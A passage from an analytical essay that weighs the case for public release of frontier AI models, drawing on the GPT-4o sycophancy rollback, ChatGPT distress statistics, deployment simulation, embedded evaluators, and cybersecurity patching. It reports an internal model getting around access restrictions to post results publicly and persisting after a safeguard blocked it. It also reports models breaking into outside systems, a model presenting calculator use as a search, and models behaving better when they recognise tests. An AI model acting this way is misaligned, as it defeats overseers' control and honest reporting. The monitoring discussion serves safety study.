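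The best model would be worth selling early to customers with problems that no weaker model could solve. A drug company might pay enough to outweigh the value of the research the developer gave up to serve it. But the developer could serve a few such customers under private contracts, at prices no ordinary subscriber would pay and with far fewer chips than a public release would need.

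## Whether public use reveals problems that private testing misses

In the illustrative sum, learning from users was a gain of 2, with or without rivals. If a developer can learn some safety lessons only from public use, the true figure could be much higher, and a lone leader would have a reason to release models even without competition. OpenAI has described several of its own failures in enough detail to test this.

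### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem arose in the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

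This can happen, as in a hypothetical case where the main signal gives a frank answer 10 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. The frank answer wins 8.8 to 6.6 if the ratings carry 20 percent of the weight, but loses 7.8 to 6.4 if they carry 60 percent.

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the update, which test a model without real users, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

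The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version had been fully available for about two days before the first fix and about four before OpenAI finished removing it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used the service every week.

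OpenAI reversed the update quickly, but this is weak evidence that only public use could have caught the problem. Its staff knew about the risk, its testers had noticed something, and the company could have written a test for sycophancy before release, as it promised to do afterward. The A/B test with a small number of users had also been misleading, because it measured whether people liked the model, and the model's flaw was that it tried too hard to please them. OpenAI credits the discovery to early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", but doesn't explain why similar signals had been misleading a few days earlier.

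OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year before. This would have been hard to discover in private, because testers can examine how a model answers such requests but can't find out how many people have come to depend on it.

Robert Trager told Nolan that learning from releases works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would be similar enough to their predecessors for this to work. The GPT-4o update came close to this ideal. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle, knew what it had altered and had a nearly identical model to go back to. A company that released a very different model might have more trouble finding the cause of a failure, and might find it harder to go back if customers already depended on abilities that the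 old version lacked.

Trager also objected to giving up any method of checking a model. He understood OpenAI's March 2025 statement to favor testing in a secure environment over mathematical proofs of safety, and replied that it made sense to use "all the tools that we have". By the same reasoning, secure testing is still worth doing when a company also learns from release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and warned that gradual rollouts could expose people to harmful behavior before anyone had fully dealt with it.

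### Users in distress

Some failures take much longer than a weekend to appear. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that the company had "learned over time" that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that violated its safeguards after many more messages. Testers could have held long conversations too, and OpenAI later built tests that included them, so what the company mainly learned from public use was that it needed such tests.

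OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who showed signs of distress. The table applies those rates to the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025. It also lists the old and new GPT-5 models' scores on tests of difficult conversations.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week, out of 500 million | Acceptable answers, old and new model |
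|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 27% and 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 77% and 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 50% and 97% |

These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. The groups overlap, and any method sensitive enough to find such rare conversations will flag some harmless ones. The test scores measure agreement with OpenAI's standards, and the clinicians who rated answers for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

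Still, this is the best example of the doctrine working as OpenAI describes it. The company measured a problem in public use, wrote tests for it and retrained the model. It estimated that unsatisfactory answers in real conversations fell by 65 to 80 percent. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. OpenAI would have found it hard to produce the same estimates from a private trial. Among 1,000 randomly chosen users, only one or two would probably show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and a company's testers are not a random sample of the public.

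Users may have suffered serious harm while OpenAI learned these lessons. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning and taking his own life. Fortune (2025) reported further lawsuits that November, in which a lawyer accused the company of rushing GPT-4o to market without adequate safeguards. In the Raine case, OpenAI responded that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

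The litigation has grown since. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had ordered 13 cases coordinated. By early September 2026, NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) had counted more than 30 suits, most of them about ChatGPT, against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in October over various alleged violations.

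One complaint challenges the doctrine itself. Tech Justice Law, an organization on the plaintiffs' side, objects to a strategy of "releasing powerful AI products to the public and learning from what happens", and calls the death of a user named Joshua a foreseeable result of inadequate testing. OpenAI's case for learning by release depends on the claim that testing could not have foreseen such harms. If the plaintiffs are right, users were harmed while OpenAI learned what it could have learned before release. The ignored warnings about GPT-4o partly support this view. The number of users in distress supports OpenAI more, because no laboratory test could have measured it.

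A company can also notice a danger and fail to act on it. According to NPR, OpenAI didn't alert the police when it first flagged the account of a person later accused of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Altman apologized to the community for this.

### What OpenAI learned from a model it hadn't released

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that the company's own staff found in an internal model. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it behaved in ways that the existing evaluations hadn't captured.

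In one case, staff told the model to share its results only within the company, but it got around restrictions on outside access and posted them publicly. Earlier models had given up at such obstacles. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and kept trying after a safeguard blocked it. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, so they could allow every step of a sequence that nobody would have approved as a whole.

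OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. The comparison wasn't exact, because the model may not have attempted the same thing each time. OpenAI then restored limited internal access, and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention.

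OpenAI concluded that this experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", although it had used the model only internally. That stretches the term a long way, because if internal use counts, a developer with no rivals could claim to follow the doctrine for years without releasing anything to the public.

The episode weakens the argument that real use has to mean public use. Developers already give their models long, open-ended tasks in research and software, and their staff can inspect the records afterward. Employees may even be better able to spot failures in such work than customers, who often can't see the model's reasoning or know what its safeguards were supposed to stop.

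Private use can still harm the public, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in that same month. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists similar cases at other companies. Anthropic disclosed that internal models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and one of Meta's models reportedly compromised another company in the same way. In August 2026, OpenAI warned in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they improve. A leader that kept its best model private would spare users the model's mistakes, but it could still endanger people who never agreed to take part in a test.

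### Replaying old conversations

A developer can also learn how the public would use a new model without releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. AI graders then check the new answers for bad behavior. OpenAI first removes identifying details and uses only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models.

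In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulating deployment could predict a model's misbehavior before release, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior. When the real frequency of a behavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's standard test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54 percent of the time on the same categories. The simulation would also have revealed before launch that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

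For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of that calculator behavior per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix. They also found that, averaged over all 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

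Realistic conversations also help because models can often recognize a test and may behave better during one. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests, the model classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all conversations from traditional evaluations.

Replaying users' conversations through an unreleased model makes release less necessary for a company without close rivals. The method requires many users, but they can be using an older model. A company with a billion people on last year's model could replay their conversations through its best private model every week. OpenAI has done something similar for internal use, with 120,000 records of employees' coding work.

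But replaying past conversations can't show what people would do with abilities they have never had. OpenAI acknowledged that users may adapt to a more capable model and ask it for different things, and its simulations cover only the next answer, not how a relationship with a chatbot develops over months. The method also can't measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a one in ten chance of containing it.

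### Testers from outside

Limited access brings in people who don't share the developer's habits. OpenAI has let independent groups examine early versions of its models since GPT-4. With GPT-5, these groups tested its tendency to deceive and its ability to work alone, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks. Until recently, though, outside groups often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company supervises a model, which outsiders can't judge from the model's answers.

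Embedded evaluators work inside the company they evaluate, with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, one person from the nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought one weakness would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Members of the public couldn't have found it because they never use that system.

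METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they couldn't question the model involved. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined participating companies' most capable internal models, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically without waiting for public releases. A leading company that released nothing could therefore still allow outside scrutiny.

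OpenAI might not submit to much outside scrutiny. In November 2026, it announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but agreed that it fell short. Apollo, for example, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, whereas customers can describe what a public model did without such permission.

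### Which problems each source can find

The four sources of learning are good at finding different problems.

| Source | Rare events | Creative misuse | Social effects | Failures in long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Slow, and limited to what staff do | Poor | Very poor | Good, if the company monitors the work |
| Limited access | Somewhat better | Good in the testers' own fields | Poor | Good, if testers have enough time |
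| Embedded evaluators | Good for events already in the records | Good for gaps in internal safeguards | Poor | Very good |
| General release | Best | Best, but some misuse will succeed | Best | Good, but customers bear the failures |

General release reveals more rare failures than private testing partly because it is faster. Suppose a model fails at random in one conversation in a million. Its developer needs about three million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. If 5,000 employees each hold 20 conversations a day, that takes a month. If 500 million users each hold one a day, it takes less than ten minutes. A company with a secure lead can spare the month, which a company in a close race may not be able to do. More time wouldn't help if the failure occurred only with young children or people in a mental health crisis, because employees' conversations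 would hardly ever include such users.

Misuse is harder to anticipate because it depends on other people's aims. Outside experts can try many attacks in private, but criminals have different skills and more varied goals, and they aren't limited to a testing period. The tools around a model also change, and a private test before release can't cover tools invented later. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends testing again after major updates and after outside advances that might let users draw new abilities from a model.

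Public use has no good substitute for finding social effects. OpenAI has AI judges search past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, then examine whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it. This can reveal problems nobody had thought to test for, but only if people are using the model in their ordinary lives. A long trial with volunteers could find some of the same effects more safely, but it would miss those that appear only once a whole school or workplace has changed its habits.

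Public use therefore reveals some problems that private testing misses, but not all problems require it. This gives a company without rivals a reason to keep a large public service running, but a weaker reason to offer its best model there. The company could learn about loneliness, dependence and common kinds of fraud from an older model, and study long tasks with its own staff. But it would learn much less about how the public would use or misuse abilities that only its newest model had.

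## Whether society adapts between releases

Gradual release is also supposed to give everyone outside the company time to adjust. Splitting one jump in capability into four steps helps only if people adapt between them, so this half of the doctrine depends on what legislators, businesses and ordinary users do before the next model arrives.

### What adaptation means

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". It divides the path to harm into five stages: a developer builds a model, people get access to it, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm causes wider damage. A company intervenes in the first two stages when it withholds a model or trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and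 society adapts by intervening in the other three.

In one example from Bernardi and colleagues, a criminal hoping to steal military secrets uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff. For avoidance, the company can hide its employees' contact details, which makes the attack harder to attempt. For defense, it can train staff to spot such emails and limit who may open sensitive files. For remedy, it can keep false documents on its servers so that buyers of the stolen files can't rely on them.

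Society adapts by repeating three steps. People identify and assess the risks, find and compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure the results, which inform the next round. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. Knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee a quick response. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms.

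Staged release doesn't count as adaptation in this framework because it changes who has the model. The paper recommends it because it gives society time to adapt, and notes that developers can monitor use while access is limited. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues similarly wrote in *Democratising AI* (2023) that staged release may give societies "time and notice" to protect vulnerable systems and institutions. But Bernardi and colleagues don't expect developers' restraint to delay a capability for long. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

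A developer can provide time and information, but other people have to use them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) described efforts to build resilience to AI as poorly funded, uneven and largely untested. OpenAI had committed $50 million to causes such as AI literacy, while its Stargate data center project involved pledges of $500 billion, ten thousand times as much. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is far larger than the $50 million commitment, but resilience is only one of the causes it covers.

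### Laws and models on different timetables

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is a convenient point from which to measure how long the law has taken.

| Rule | Applies from | Months after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 37 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 49 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 (audits from 2028) | 49 (audits at least 61) |
| EU duties for high-risk uses of AI | December 2027 | 60 |
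| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028 | 68 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices were due to begin a year later. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first delay is sixteen months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and at that pace it would release seven models in sixteen months.

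American states have acted faster but required less. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect three months later and gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident. New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits don't start until 2028.

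Comparing the intervals makes the law look slower than it is. A duty to report incidents applies to each new model without being rewritten. Legislators can also act quickly against a harm they can see. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people, and that ban took effect on December 2, 2026, about four months after the amendment did. This supports OpenAI's view that governments respond more to systems they have seen than to forecasts. But the ban came after people had used such apps to hurt others, while the rules meant to prevent harm in hiring and medicine were postponed.

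### What defenders did with a head start

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners limited access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. The project is among the closest things to a direct test of whether people use the time a developer gives them.

Companies with their own engineers used it well. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

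Open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers, fared worse. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded Anthropic's count for May, which the company has since updated.

| Anthropic's open-source reports | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
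| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share with a patch doubled. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the remaining reports, even if no more arrived.

The backlog is less dangerous than it looks, because many reports are minor or wrong. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the 3,225 reports it sent directly to maintainers, without an outside firm checking them, may include false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool curl, examined 34 of the reports he had received and concluded that 19 weren't security flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5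 percent as serious, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

Even the number of fixes is in dispute. VulnCheck, the security company that employs Garrity, counted 217 in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, with only 15 added since September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Anthropic's own total was 629. Cornelißen (*Glasswing*, 2026) replied that part of VulnCheck's criticism misread the figures, and that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). By either count, people were finding open-source flaws much faster than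 they were fixing them.

A more capable model doesn't remove that bottleneck. Anthropic reported that businesses had used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It said they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code. But some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

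The head start was also short. By October, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Barry had found about as capable at cybersecurity as OpenAI's models from March and April. It may not have matched Mythos, but attackers no longer needed an American company's permission to use a strong model. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70 percent of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explained that, under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

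According to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026), the Foundation had found one of the vulnerabilities in 2024 but made little progress on it for months. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reported that the Foundation blamed a shortage of specialists and its practice of deciding by consensus. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) adds that researchers had found several worrying bugs that year, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them.

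In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over machines running PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that a small group then worked in secret for about ten weeks on a fix that changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The PHP project brought the release forward after the flaws' identification numbers appeared on internet forums and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack.

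Nine days later, Whittaker wrote that the feared wave of mass hacking had mostly not happened. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. That is hard to settle, because a fast response and an exaggerated danger would look much the same afterward. Another flaw that could let attackers run code had become public two days after the October fixes, and PHP was still preparing the patch on November 19, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*.

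PHP's developers had plenty of time after 2024 and used little of it, but they finished a very large repair in ten weeks once Calif showed them a working attack. This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that people respond to capabilities they have seen. However, Calif gave its demonstration in private. Its researchers needed a capable model and the developers needed to see what it had found, but neither group needed the whole public to have the same model.

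The interval between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 was also ten weeks. Each new model probably leaves fewer flaws that are too hard to exploit. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. If each new model exposes several more flaws of the same size, a repair that takes one release interval is too slow.

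### Whether the public thinks it has enough time

In an October 2026 poll, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Americans therefore don't feel they are getting the gradual transition OpenAI promised.

The poll is weaker evidence about whether people are adapting, because someone can learn to use AI well and still want it to slow down. In the same poll, 21 percent of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. The question about speed was also about development, so the 64 percent may want slower research, less frequent launches or both.

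OpenAI also argued that early access would give people a say while the stakes were low. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, eight times as many people chose "too fast" as "too slowly". Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public five days later, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the following month. Both companies had presumably planned these launches long before the poll, but the timing shows that public opinion has little effect on release schedules unless a government acts on it.

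### What would have happened without release

Some of these responses probably depended on the public using the technology. OpenAI wouldn't have built its tests for emotional reliance if users hadn't become attached to ChatGPT, and European legislators would have had less reason to ban fake nude images if nobody could make them with an app. Other responses started earlier. The Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. According to Bernardi and colleagues, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding software flaws.

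Release also speeds up the development of the next model because, as Friar described, revenue from wider use pays for further research and computing power. Suppose that without public release, the developer adds one unit of capability every three months and society absorbs one every six, as in the earlier example where capability rose twice as fast as people could adapt. Society ends the year two units behind. Now suppose that release lets society absorb a unit every four months, because people learn from experience, but its income lets the developer add one every two months. Six units arrive and society absorbs three, so it ends the year three behind even though it adapted 50 percent faster.

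OpenAI argues that people gain experience from each release, but it also has to account for the faster research that their money makes possible. Nobody has measured either effect. A developer could avoid much of this problem by spending the income on something else, but if it had close rivals, it would risk falling behind them.

### What a leader without rivals could change

A developer with a secure lead could control the interval between releases, which no single company controls now. Suppose three leading developers each release a model every six months, evenly spaced, so a new one comes out every two months. If one of them starts waiting a year, the average interval rises only from 2 months to 2.4. If a lone leader made the same change, the interval would rise from 6 months to 12.

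Those months would help most where people already know what to do but lack the staff to do it, as with the open-source backlog. They would help less in a case like PHP's before August 2026, when nobody felt any urgency. A leader that wanted people to use the time would have to show them what was coming and help pay for the repairs. It could also make its next release depend on a result, for example by waiting until maintainers had patched most of the serious flaws its last model had found. OpenAI's 2023 plan lacked a condition of this kind. The leader would also have to slow its research to keep the next step small.

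In cybersecurity, limited access could produce much of the same adaptation as general release, because fairly few people have to act and one patch protects everyone who installs it. A developer can also do some of the work without giving outsiders the model. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes using an unreleased research model to find critical flaws in browsers and operating systems. The company also scans open-source projects for free with its strongest models if their maintainers ask. In October 2026 it reorganized its limited access into three tiers, but experts still considered fixing the flaws the main bottleneck, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

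Published test results could do something similar for legislators. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page account of Mythos Preview while keeping the model from the public. Officials can write rules from such an account, and they would have years to do it if no rival were close. But they would have to trust the company, because few outsiders could check its results. Schneier made the same complaint about a much smaller matter. The account would be far more useful if evaluators had their own access to the model.

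Neither substitute would do much to help schools, workplaces or families adapt, because people can't learn from a test report how a model will change their habits. But they would have less to adapt to before they could use the model, since most of the fraud, dependence and cheating it might cause begins when people get access. A lone leader that withheld a model would therefore postpone much of the adjustment until it released the model or a rival caught up.

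Some effects would come before release. A developer could use an unreleased model to do work that other businesses now sell, and those businesses would lose customers to a system they had never been able to try.

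## What developers did when they were ahead, 2020 to 2025

No developer has yet had a clearly secure lead, but a few have had a model that no rival had publicly matched. Their handling of those models is an imperfect natural experiment, because the companies differed in much more than the size of their leads.

### Selling GPT-3 with few competitors

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, it was far better than any other publicly known model. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traced how long others took to catch up. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta was the first to share the weights of an equally good model, which it did with approved researchers after 23 months.

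OpenAI widened access to GPT-3 in steps. Rethink Priorities estimated that the company had delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper by about four months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. In June 2020 OpenAI gave approved users a free two-month trial of its API, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). It reviewed each customer's product before launch. By September it had received tens of thousands of applications and agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020). By March 2022 it had ended the API waiting list.

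No rival forced OpenAI to release GPT-3, which makes it the best evidence from these years that a developer will release a model even when it is ahead. OpenAI also learned about misuse during this time. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it had limited how much text customers could generate because it feared they would produce long pieces of propaganda. A pilot study then found that the limits did little to reduce violations. OpenAI stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model, some for purposes it hadn't expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products.

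OpenAI was also open about wanting revenue. OpenAI (2020) called the API "a revenue source to help us cover costs" and said that working with customers would show what goes wrong when people use AI in the real world. Rethink Priorities estimated the total computing cost of developing GPT-3 at about $49 million, with a 90 percent interval of $15 million to $130 million. OpenAI had at first thought of GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system" and turned it into a product once it saw a use for the income, so a leader with plenty of money might have kept it in the laboratory.

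Publishing and selling GPT-3 also helped competitors. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something similar, but Rethink Priorities concluded that they hadn't understood how useful such a model would be. It estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, others would have needed about six months to discover this, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. A company determined to protect its lead would have kept quiet, though OpenAI may have thought a six-month lead wasn't worth protecting.

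Rethink Priorities estimated that DeepMind held back its paper on the language model Gopher for nine months, partly to delay wide access. Solaiman classed Gopher as fully closed even after DeepMind had described it. So for much of 2021, OpenAI's customers were using what looked like the best language model in the world while DeepMind privately had a better one.

### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google had a capable chatbot years before it offered one to the public. The fullest account is a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, worked on a chatbot first called Meena and later LaMDA. Google described Meena in a 2020 paper, and the team asked to release it, at least in a limited form. Google's leaders refused, saying it didn't meet the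 company's principles on safety and fairness.

In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed two prerecorded conversations in which the language model LaMDA answered as Pluto and as a paper airplane. In the accompanying announcement, *LaMDA*, Google warned that language models could absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information. Google showed a public demonstration called AI Test Kitchen in 2022, but it didn't announce a general chatbot, Bard, until February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT's launch.

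It's hard to say how far ahead Google was, because outsiders couldn't test LaMDA. Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* described LaMDA as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better. In an April 2026 interview covered by PPC Land, a marketing news site, Pichai said Google had "even conceived the product" that became ChatGPT, but that the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google had a higher bar for quality. If he's right, Google was ahead in research but didn't yet have a product it could safely sell.

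Google's safety concerns had some basis. People who used tools built on LaMDA said the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. But executives also worried about Google's reputation and about search advertising, according to the *Journal*. Search advertising brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, told Big Technology that Google feared bad publicity and remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler. Mustafa Suleyman, who had pushed for a launch from inside Google, recalled that about half of the people involved were in favor, while the rest worried about safety and the effect on search, ITC.ua reported.

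Those worries about search look like the replacement effect, since a chatbot that answers a question directly may displace a page of paid links. Google's dominance of search was also much more secure than its lead in chatbots, and the search business may have let the company wait. In December 2022, Pichai and Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. OpenAI, with much less to lose, had released ChatGPT about two weeks earlier.

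Google did use related technology in search. Pichai said that two other language models, BERT and MUM, had produced some of the biggest improvements in search quality of the period. Billions of people benefited from those models but couldn't talk to them. This was similar to OpenAI's option of releasing a model's outputs instead of the model itself, and the public learned almost nothing about chatbots from it.

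The episode also shows that a leading developer can hold back a release even when employees push for it. De Freitas and Shazeer, two of Google's most valuable researchers, were frustrated enough to plan their departure. Pichai personally asked them to stay but wouldn't promise to release the chatbot. In late 2021 they left to found Character Technologies, which released its own chatbot the following year. Their departure didn't lead Google to release LaMDA.

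### The early Claude

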